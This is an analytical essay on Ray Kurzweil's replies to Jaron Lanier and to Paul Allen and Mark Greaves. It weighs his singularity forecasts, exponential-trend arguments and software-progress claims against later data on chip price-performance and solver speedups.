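# Ray Kurzweil's replies to Jaron Lanier and Paul Allen

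## The two exchanges and the forecast they dispute

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has argued since the 1980s that machines will match human intelligence by about the middle of the twenty-first century and then far exceed it. He bases the forecast on his view that information technology grows exponentially, so that the amount of computation a dollar buys, for example, multiplies by a constant factor each year instead of rising by a constant amount. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, criticized the forecast in 2000, chiefly because he saw no sign that software was improving the way hardware was. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized it again in 2011, chiefly because they thought the brain would get harder to understand as scientists studied it more deeply. Kurzweil wrote a reply to each critique.

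### The law of accelerating returns and the singularity

Kurzweil calls the general claim behind his forecast the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. The first steps of life took billions of years, while Homo sapiens emerged in hundreds of thousands. In his view, technology continues this process because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He added a second feedback, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself grows. He regards Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as only one instance of the law of accelerating returns.

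In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate after *t* years is 2^(*t*/10) times the starting rate, the total over a century is about 14,800 years, and he also assumed that the doubling time would shrink, which raises the total. But there is no agreed measure of a "year of progress", so the figure illustrates the effect of repeated doubling and offers little evidence that the doubling is happening.

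Kurzweil expected the singularity further along this curve. He traced the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. In the 1960s I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design their own successors, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, tied the word "singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil asked his readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would spend part of it making themselves more intelligent still. This would look like a rupture in history to an unaided person, although Kurzweil said it would not be one mathematically, because the growth rates would stay finite.

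### Two attacks and two replies

Lanier coined the term "virtual reality" and founded VPL, the first company to try to build it. In 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places share a simulated environment over the Internet. That September, Edge, an online forum where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays, published Lanier (2000), *One Half a Manifesto*. Edge's page is now dated November, but Leitl (2000), *Lanier's losing his edge?*, copied the text to a mailing list on 29 September. Lanier called his essay half a manifesto because a full one would also have praised the computer culture he enjoyed.

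While Lanier was writing his answers to the Edge commenters, he and Kurzweil happened to speak one after the other at an event in Atlanta. This led Lanier to write *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, which Edge published on 20 November. In it, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered the essay and the postscript together. The reply is dated 29 July 2001, and Edge published it in its 88th edition, dated 4 August. By 30 July it was also available on KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's own website for writing about artificial intelligence and the singularity. The mailing-list thread of Molloy (2001), *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, had described the site as new in February. The site republished Lanier's postscript in full beside the reply, but only the opening of the essay. *Excerpts from "One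 Half of a Manifesto"* (Lanier, 2000) stops after the first of the essay's six topics and links to Edge for the rest. Lanier made his argument about software under the fifth topic, so people who read only Kurzweil's site saw the reply to that argument but not the argument itself.

Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, in October 2011. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* linked the timing to the Singularity Summit, which met in New York that week. Greaves worked for Allen's company Vulcan, and Allen had funded a large brain-research institute, which gives some weight to their central idea of a "complexity brake" on neuroscience. Kurzweil's reply first appeared a week later, also in *Technology Review*.

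Kurzweil (2011) opened *Kurzweil responds: Don't underestimate the Singularity* by complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, but had apparently not read it, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil added that he had written the book specifically to answer critics of his earlier work, including those who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated.

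Kurzweil carried arguments from one text to the next. In 2001 he told Lanier that the design of the brain cannot be very complex, because the human genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information once repetitions are removed. He made the same argument in his 2005 book, in the passage that *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces, but gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes. His 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, contains a direct answer to Allen. Matt Ridley, who found that answer persuasive, reported the figure there as 25 million.

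### The dates

Lanier had described believers who expected a new "criticality" in about 2020, and in the postscript he placed Kurzweil's singularity about a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil rejected both dates and gave his own:

- by 2020, $1,000 would buy enough computation to emulate a human brain;
- by around 2030, the software would exist;
- by 2040 or 2050, nonbiological intelligence would dominate the purely biological kind, which is what he meant by the singularity for the purposes of the argument.

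Lanier had therefore tied the hardware date to consequences that Kurzweil expected two or three decades later. The correction also weakens one of Lanier's charges, because Kurzweil himself allowed ten years between the first date and the second to account for the fact that a fast machine without the right program can only calculate quickly.

Kurzweil's dates have moved very little. In *The Singularity*, an Edge talk from about the same time, he recalled that his first book had machines matching people sometime between 2020 and 2050. In the talk he put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected total machine intelligence to overtake total human intelligence around 2030. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, still expected human-level machines "within a quarter century". The dates people now associate with him are 2029 for human-level intelligence,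 which the publisher of a later Kurzweil book repeats in its note on him, and 2045 for the singularity. Allen and Greaves disputed the 2045 date, according to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' summary of their article. The 2029 date is easier to hold him to, because Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that the singularity has "divergent definitions", and people could still argue after 2045 about whether one kind of intelligence "dominates" another.

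### Cybernetic totalism

Lanier aimed at a whole outlook, and the forecast was only its most dramatic part. He called the outlook "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience either does not exist or is an unimportant side effect.
4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
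5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will very soon overwhelm people and everything else.

Lanier accepted cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of feedback and control, as one way of looking at things, but objected to people who treated it as the only way. Harvey Blume, writing in The American Prospect, thought this objection was the essay's most distinctive point and observed that nearly all the respondents had ignored it and argued about practical matters. Kurzweil's reply fits that description, since he declined the label "cybernetic totalist" in a parenthesis and went on to the particulars.

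The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had named as one of the outlook's sharpest exponents, was ruder. Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, quoted his answer on Edge: "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." Lanier had written that the grand forecasts follow, seemingly inevitably, from the worldview that Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins had articulated, and had wondered what the two of them thought of such forecasts. By Du Pasquier's account, Dennett rejected one such forecast despite holding that worldview. He dismissed the hope of physical immortality through cell repair any time soon as a technocratic fantasy that underestimates how complex life is.

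### Consciousness and the circle of empathy

Kurzweil partly agreed with Lanier about the third belief. Lanier recalled debates in which Dennett would call experience an illusion that arises because one part of the machine has to model the rest. Lanier replied that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience is the one thing that nobody can explain away as an illusion. Kurzweil agreed that consciousness is the most important question about what exists, and wrote that a world with nobody to experience it "may as well not exist". But he thought he understood why some people deny it. No instrument can detect subjective experience in another being unless its builder has put philosophical assumptions into it, so a person can hold a consistent scientific picture of the world that leaves consciousness out.

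They disagreed about machines. Lanier pictured each person drawing an imaginary "circle of empathy" around whatever deserves respect, rights and treatment as an approximate equal. He left computers outside, among the things that deserve less, but did not claim to have proved that they belong there. He wrote that where to draw the circle is ultimately a matter of faith, though he also had practical and political reasons for his own choice.

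Kurzweil at first took Lanier's circle to be the boundary of the self, and remarked that people identify only weakly with their toes and often count loved ones as part of themselves. Later in the reply he returned to the circle in Lanier's sense and made a better challenge. He wrote that computers could already emulate a neuron, and even a substantial cluster of neurons, in great detail. If Lanier would put neurons inside the circle, Kurzweil asked, where would he draw the line between one emulated neuron and a whole emulated brain? The question is harder for anyone who thinks that living tissue is what counts than for Lanier, who had put people in his circle and never mentioned neurons. Nobody grants rights to a single brain cell, so emulating one well does not settle what anyone owes to an emulated brain.

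Kurzweil then borrowed a phrase from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had commented on Edge on 25 September 2000 that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle holds that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols by rule, and that no program, however good its answers, is enough by itself to produce understanding or a mind. Kurzweil charged that Lanier, like Searle, simply assumes that a computer cannot be as subtle or as conscious as a brain. This is a little unfair as a complaint about Lanier's logic, since he had announced that his position rested on faith, but it seems about right as a description of his sympathies. Lanier doubted that anyone could measure what a computer does, or even establish that it is one, without a cultural context, and joked that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater. Searle had similarly argued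 that physical objects count as computers only relative to someone who interprets them that way.

### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a human judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Lanier objected that a machine could pass because people had become more like machines, rather than because it had become more like a person. He thought people were changing in this way every day. He wrote that Americans borrow money they do not need because doing so improves the credit ratings that programs compute for them, and so they make themselves stupid to make the software seem smart. He concluded that "we have caused the Turing test to be passed", and that belief in artificial intelligence does practical damage by making people more willing to put up with bad programs.

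Kurzweil answered as if the claim concerned the Loebner contest, an annual competition on whose prize committee he had once sat. He wrote that the contest was only a "narrow" Turing test on restricted subjects, and that no machine had yet passed the test as Turing described it. Neither point answers Lanier's argument, because Lanier had mentioned the contest only to call it a distraction. He was arguing that a test comparing a machine with a person cannot show whether the machine has become smarter or the person stupider. Kurzweil had a more relevant answer elsewhere in the reply, where he listed things machines could already do, such as reading electrocardiograms and guiding missiles, since success at these tasks does not depend on people becoming stupider. He also complained that once a program achieves some goal of artificial intelligence, people stop counting it as intelligence, which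 does describe some of Lanier's impatience with the field.

### Destiny and the rich

Lanier thought these ideas resembled religion. He called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine of the last days, and compared it to Marxism because both trust in historical predestination. Kurzweil replied that the acceleration was inevitable but no particular story of the century was, and that technology would go on amplifying both creative and destructive impulses. He then wrote that evolution moves toward greater intelligence, beauty and love, that people have described God as having these same qualities without limit, and that evolution is therefore moving in a "spiritual direction". This passage may make Lanier's comparison to religion more convincing.

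Lanier himself feared growing inequality of wealth. Computer networks let people build fortunes in months instead of decades, and if the rich gain faster than the poor, the gap between them keeps growing. So far the rich and everyone else have had much the same bodies, but he thought that within twenty or thirty years the richest might buy genetically improved children or something close to immortality, and become in effect another species. He guessed that near-immortality would be cheap if information technology got much better, but affordable only to the richest if software stayed as bad as it was, because managing living cells in fine detail is largely a programming problem. He was not sure that cheap near-immortality would be preferable, since the same advances would make biological weapons cheap and the planet would run out of room.

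Kurzweil answered that unequal access is nothing new, and that the price of information technology falls so steadily that each product is soon almost free. He pointed to the large amount of good, free information on the web that had not existed a few years earlier. Lanier had already accepted the result if medical prices fell the same way, so on this point they disagreed only about whether the software would be good enough. Kurzweil did not address the rest of the worry. If a treatment reaches everyone twenty years late, its first buyers still get a twenty-year head start, and the gap between the top and the bottom can widen while both rise.

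## Whether exponential trends can be projected forward

Kurzweil's dates, and his answer about the rich, depend on computation getting exponentially cheaper for decades. Lanier accepted that computers had been getting bigger and faster, but he doubted that anyone could safely project such a trend forward, and doubted even more that one smooth curve describes all of history.

### Lanier's counterexamples

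Lanier offered an example to show how easily Kurzweil could be "stacking the deck" with his data points. A curve that runs from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent Mars failures shows space exploration dying out. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way. He thought the extrapolation was meaningless, but saw no real difference between it and Kurzweil's.

He also objected to putting different kinds of things on one graph. In Atlanta, Kurzweil had shown a history of life with the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, at the foot of the curve and modern technology at the top. The objection seems right to me for that graph.

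The shape of a graph that plots how quickly one milestone follows another depends on which milestones its maker counts. People know recent inventions in more detail than older ones, so their lists tend to bunch toward the present whether or not the pace of invention increased.

Lanier saw evolution as a search through possible designs that occasionally enters an enclosed region and explores it exponentially until it runs out of room. He thought exponential growth was common in the history of life, but local and bounded. His example was the dinosaurs, which grew larger and larger in an arms race. He imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting descendants tall enough to touch the moon. The race stopped, perhaps because of an impact from space, and other arms races replaced it.

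Lanier's example from *Time* magazine is of a forecast that got the trend right but its consequences wrong. In 1966, by Lanier's account, *Time* predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from working for a living, and that each would receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Productivity did keep growing exponentially, but people went on working. Lanier suggested several reasons, including the public's rejection of nuclear energy, growing inequality, and the influence of the work ethic on law and habit. Kurzweil replied that one wrong prediction does not discredit all discussion of trends. That is true, but he could make the same mistake as *Time* even if all his hardware projections proved correct.

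An older forecast looks even more like Kurzweil's. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal mining fell behind its nineteenth-century doubling rate long before then.

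### S-curves and the five paradigms

Kurzweil could answer that coal is a single technology, and that he never expected any single technology to grow forever. In his 2001 reply, he described each technology as following an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes exponential, and levels off as the technology nears its limits. An S-curve far below its ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. Kurzweil claims that near the ceiling, as improvements become harder to find, engineers and investors have more reason to look for a different method, which then starts its own S-curve.

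Kurzweil counted five methods, or paradigms, in twentieth-century computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum, they turned to transistors, which work on a different principle. Kurzweil expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits ten to fifteen years after 2001, and three-dimensional circuits to follow. The computer scientist Jim Gray similarly wrote in *What Next?* (1999) that exponential growth cannot go on forever, but that the industry had sustained its doubling for a century by inventing ways around each barrier.

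However, a series of S-curves adds up to a steady exponential only if each ceiling is higher than the last by about the same factor and the replacements arrive at roughly regular intervals. Economic pressure explains why people search for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that one is physically possible. Five paradigms give only four transitions, which is some evidence that the pattern will continue, but not much.

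Kurzweil's reply about the dinosaurs is stronger. A bigger animal isn't always better off, since a smaller one may be more agile, but a computer that does more for the same money is always preferable. Buyers therefore never stop rewarding improvement, whereas natural selection can stop favoring size. This reply doesn't address Lanier's other point, that dinosaurs could not have grown without limit even if size had always helped. Kurzweil discussed limits in his 2001 essay, using the example of rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until the food runs out. He argued that technology depends mainly on the tools it has already produced and on human ingenuity, and that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century.

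Transportation is a harder case for Kurzweil's law. He conceded that it was "resting at the top of an S-curve", and explained that communication now meets many of the needs that travel used to meet. This may be so, but it makes his law difficult to test, because a new paradigm would count as confirmation and the lack of one could be explained by a lack of need. In the reply, he did restrict the claim to the processing and movement of information, where he had much better data.

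Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen his data points selectively by saying that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He also asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001. Nobody could, but this shows only that computers improved, and Lanier was asking about the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's main chart used 49 "famous" machines, and a machine may well be famous because it was unusually good for its time.

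Records that other people kept for their own purposes are more convincing than data points Kurzweil chose himself. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) charts what a million dollars bought for several particle-physics experiments over three decades. Processing power per dollar doubled about every 1.3 years, which supports Kurzweil on exponential growth. But the purchases were a narrow selection, and they don't rule out a marked slowdown from about 2010. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at rates that differ between technologies. So Kurzweil did not create the pattern by choosing his points, but these findings don't show that all technology follows one curve.

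### Gas molecules and research projects

Allen and Greaves returned to the question in 2011, in an exchange with Kurzweil quoted at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog. They wrote that the law of accelerating returns and similar laws are assertions about how past rates of progress predict future ones, not physical laws, and that these assertions "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that Allen had confused a paradigm with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes eventually stopped shrinking, he said, but computing kept improving.

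He then compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the temperature and pressure of the whole gas are highly predictable. He argued that individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, while the overall price-performance of computing follows a predictable trend.

The comparison with gas molecules depends on projects varying nearly independently. Suppose the results of *N* projects each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]. For gas molecules, ρ is close to zero and *N* is enormous, so the fluctuations nearly vanish. But if ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average of a million projects is still about a third of a single project's. Computing projects share suppliers, factories, investors and designs, so their results are correlated. For example, the research group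 Epoch AI tracks the AI chips that companies buy. In its *chip performance per dollar*, the average improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year because one company's product cycle moved the whole average as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Farmer and Lafond instead model the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost falls by some average amount each year, plus a random shock that partly carries over to the next year. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts get less certain the further ahead they reach. The model worked well when Farmer and Lafond tested it on past data. A forecaster can therefore extend these trends and estimate the likely error, whereas Kurzweil gave single dates.

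Physicists can also derive the gas laws from the mechanics of molecules, and Kurzweil offered a derivation of his own law. He assumed that computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. *W* then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up learning, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

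The mathematics is fine, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first assumption, that *V* is proportional to *W*. If *V* grew only as the square root of *W*, the first version of the model would make *V* grow linearly. Kurzweil thought proportionality was conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. One could equally argue that engineers find the easy improvements first. He took the constants in his formula from the twentieth-century data, so his law is a curve fitted to that data, with a plausible explanation of why the trend should continue.

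Kurzweil's essay quotes a rival explanation from Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought Moore's law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Companies that plan around a common target will produce a smooth trend as long as they can meet it. This can't explain the trend in the decades before there was a chip industry, but it could explain much of its regularity since.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

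AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. The world spends a billion times as much, $10<sup>12</sup>, on computation each year, and so adds at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second annually, about the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil did not think this change was profound enough to count as the singularity. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 buys 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second and a year's production adds 10<sup>35</sup>, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

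Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> takes about 30 doublings, so price-performance has to double about every five months to get there in 13 years. At the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil reported in 2001, the same growth would take 30 years and end in the 2060s. Meeting the date therefore requires the growth rate itself to rise a lot. Kurzweil gave the production of the early 2030s as a range reaching 10<sup>29</sup>, so the starting point could be as high as 10<sup>20</sup> per $1,000. That would leave 20 doublings, or one every eight months.

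Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who reviewed the book in *The Singularity Is Far*, made the related point in the comments that exponential growth alone never becomes infinite, and that a literal singularity also requires the timescale of the growth to shrink. Kurzweil did not predict infinite growth, but he needed the shrinking timescale to reach the growth he predicted by 2045.

Even if the projected growth occurs, Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity is odd. AI Impacts saw no clear reason why reaching a billion times human capacity should mark the singularity when matching human capacity, in the early 2030s, should not. The billionfold level might be an upper bound, by which something disruptive should have happened, but then the disruption could come much earlier. The calculation also doesn't show whether the software would be ready.

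### The hardware forecasts

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a human brain's worth of computation by 2020, though a list in his 2001 essay gives 2023. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

Epoch AI measures chips in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> eight-bit operations per second, roughly a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure, five years after his deadline. Even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation, which is very generous, the total falls short by a factor of 14. Kurzweil had already assumed that machines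 would use cheap calculations suited to neural networks, and these chips specialize in those. However, the average includes Nvidia's high profit margins, and the best value in the data, a Google chip priced at what Google pays its manufacturers, is about two and a half times better.

The growth rate explains much of the miss. Kurzweil's fitted formula has price-performance doubling about every eleven months by the mid-2020s. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also implies a doubling roughly every 1.7 years. Computing has kept improving exponentially, as Kurzweil said it would, but the acceleration he expected in price-performance has not appeared. At the current rate, $1,000 would buy the computation he estimated for a human brain in about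 2037, and the 10<sup>26</sup> he used in his singularity calculation in the 2090s. These dates are extrapolations too, and better algorithms could reduce the computation a given task needs.

Kurzweil's forecasts about the chips themselves have a mixed record. In the 2001 essay, he expected transistor features to be only a few atoms wide by 2019 at the latest, and Moore's law to end there. Features did not shrink that far. By 2018 manufacturers were selling chips made with "seven-nanometre" processes, but the name no longer described any particular dimension. The closest wires on those chips were about 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre, well over a hundred times the width of an atom. He also expected three-dimensional chips, his sixth paradigm of computing, to take over from flat ones. Memory makers now stack cells in more than two hundred layers, and AI chips use stacked memory,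 but most processors still have their logic transistors in a single layer.

Total computation has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, almost exactly the pace that the 2045 calculation requires. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before. As Kurzweil predicted, people have put more resources into computing as it has become more useful. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 150,000 human brains by his 2001 estimate. But if costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost more than a thousand trillion dollars after 13 years,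 several times the output of the world economy.

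## Whether software improves as hardware does

Kurzweil and Lanier agreed that a fast machine also needs the right program, but Lanier thought the program was the harder part. In 2000 Lanier called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that people could not write much better software as computers got much faster. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the new hardware's capacity. He admitted this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases.

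### Why Lanier expected software to stay bad

Lanier mainly blamed brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." One wrong character can stop a program from running at all. A programmer who changes one part of a large system may break other parts that relied on its exact behavior, so it is often safer to leave old code alone and build on top of it. This leads to lock-in, where an early design persists because too much else depends on it. As a program grows, more of it is old code, and programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between parts that different people wrote for different purposes. Lanier had hated the operating system UNIX in the 1970s, and he was dismayed that investors in 2000 were obsessed with Linux, which he considered the same thing under another name.

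He thought commercial pressure made this worse. Making a future programmer's job easier takes time and money, but faster chips push companies to release new versions sooner, so programmers take shortcuts.

Faster computers also encourage people to attempt bigger problems, and the number of steps needed to solve a problem often grows faster than its size. If the number of steps grows as the square of the number of items, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only a thousand times as many items in the same time. If each extra item doubles the number of steps, it can handle only about twenty more items. For many everyday tasks, such as sorting, the number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of items, so how much this matters depends on the task.

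Lanier illustrated the point with a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 this took about an hour. In 2000, on a far faster laptop, it took all night. The mathematics of algorithms probably explains little of the slowdown, because the number of steps in indexing is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Sorting may add a logarithmic factor, but that factor rises by only a quarter between a hundred million items and ten billion. Lanier's other explanation, which he called "messy" scaling, is better. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks. If capacity grows a hundredfold and reading speed tenfold, a full disk takes ten times as long to read, however fast the processor is.

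Some of Lanier's colleagues thought that only one layer of a system had to improve quickly. For example, a neural network running on Linux might grow until it was clever enough to rewrite the operating system underneath it. Lanier replied that in every known case "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs adapt quickly to new drugs, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, but it would look much like every other applet. He suggested that evolution as a whole might be slow because workable changes to complex systems take a long time to find, and that software might have the same problem. He offered this only as "metaphorical support" for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic to software, not just a result of human error.

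Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, maintaining computers would occupy almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". He concluded, more cautiously, that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". This claim is weaker because it allows software to improve a great deal whenever somebody has a good enough idea.

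### Kurzweil's answers in 2001

Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle. He pointed to programs that land airplanes and monitor patients in critical care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. These examples show that complex software can be reliable, but Lanier had said that nobody could make software both reliable and modifiable except approximately and at great expense. Landing software fits that claim fairly well, because it does one well-defined job and its makers spend heavily on testing and change it cautiously.

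Kurzweil invited anyone who thought computers had become less responsive to try working on a fifteen-year-old one. In his view, delays persist because users keep asking for more functions, and faster chips would soon remove the delays if users stopped asking. This seems right, and it also partly explains the indexing example, since Lanier's new laptop held far more files. Kurzweil's answer on lock-in is less convincing. He asked why lock-in had not prevented the Internet from expanding, but a design can expand enormously even when lock-in makes it hard to change. The Internet still relied on protocols whose designers had not planned for untrustworthy users.

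Kurzweil's most striking example was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech, and needed three hours of training. In 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words in continuous speech, more accurately, after five minutes of training. Vocabulary per dollar had risen 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling every 1.2 years. However, a larger vocabulary and better statistical models also need a faster computer, and at the one-year doubling time he gave for hardware, its price-performance would have improved about 65,000-fold over those years. The market had also grown, and because a program costs almost nothing to copy, a company with many customers can charge each of them much less. So the example shows that the product improved, but not how much of the improvement came from software.

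Kurzweil estimated from his own forty years of experience that productivity in software development doubled about every six years. He said three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more would have needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. If "a few" means three, that is about a 14-fold gain, close to the 18-fold gain that doubling every six years would give.

Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubles every six years, and he presented this as evidence that software improves exponentially too. But his numbers mostly support Lanier's complaint that software was not keeping up with hardware. With hardware doubling every year, the ratio of hardware performance to software productivity doubles roughly every 14 months. Over 30 years, software productivity grows 32-fold, while hardware improves about a billion-fold.

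Kurzweil did not concede that machine intelligence is out of reach, because productivity measures how much software a programmer can produce, and an intelligent program might not need to be very long. He hoped to take its methods from the brain. He also pointed to self-organizing methods, such as neural networks, in which a programmer writes a learning procedure and the system gets most of its complexity from data. A small fault in such a system tends to make it slightly worse instead of stopping it. Kurzweil warned that these methods were not an easy shortcut. Lanier, who had taken part in research on evolving programs, said that a decade of that research had produced nothing that would improve software in general.

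### The planning problem that took 82 years

Kurzweil had better evidence by 2011. Allen and Greaves had argued that faster computers would not be enough without smarter programs. He answered with an example from linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

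Kurzweil took the example from a report to the US president by a council of scientific advisers. The council credited it to Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore’s Law* (2011) quoted Edward Lazowska, who had co-chaired the report's working group, as saying that such gains make even the gains from Moore's law "look trivial". Lazowska conceded that progress is harder to measure for non-numerical tasks.

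Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, described the test behind the figure. Robert Bixby had helped develop CPLEX, a commercial program for solving such problems. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, with a planning model of about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to account for the slower processors of 1988, gives 82 years. The 82 years is therefore evidently a calculation, although the software factor in it was measured.

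All three versions used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig had proposed in 1947. This is an awkward case for Lanier, because CPLEX was fifteen years old and its basic method more than fifty, and the program still got thousands of times faster. But the planning problem was unusual, as a comparison with broader tests shows:

| Test | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Source |
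|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500× | about 1,000× | Bixby |
| Linear programs, average | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1,600× | Bixby's 2012 history |
| Linear programs, average | about 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programs, average | about 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | Koch and colleagues |

The first average comes from Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). By that average, algorithms still improved more than hardware, but by a factor of two instead of 43. Bixby also reported "essentially no improvements" in the standard linear-programming algorithms after 2004. The rapid progress behind Kurzweil's example had ended about seven years before he cited it in 2011.

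Progress continued in mixed-integer programming, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions of CPLEX and obtained a 29,000-fold improvement from 1991 to 2007. The largest single gain, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added about thirty years of neglected theory to the program. Software progress can therefore be very uneven, because ideas may go unused for decades.

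In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared the fastest solver of each period for each problem, on the same computer. Solvers for linear programs became nine times faster, which means that their speed doubled about every 6.3 years. This happens to be close to Kurzweil's estimate of how long programmers' productivity takes to double. For mixed-integer programs, speed doubled every 3.5 years.

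Koch and colleagues warned that these averages vary widely between problems and considerably understate the progress, since they include only problems that both generations of software could solve. In one standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day on a modern computer. The best new solver typically solved them in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues declined to convert this into a speed-up, because the result could range from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure. They also cited a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX that found an average gain of only 68-fold, compared with Bixby's 29,000-fold. A time limit probably explains part of the difference, since it caps the measured gain on every problem that the old version cannot finish.

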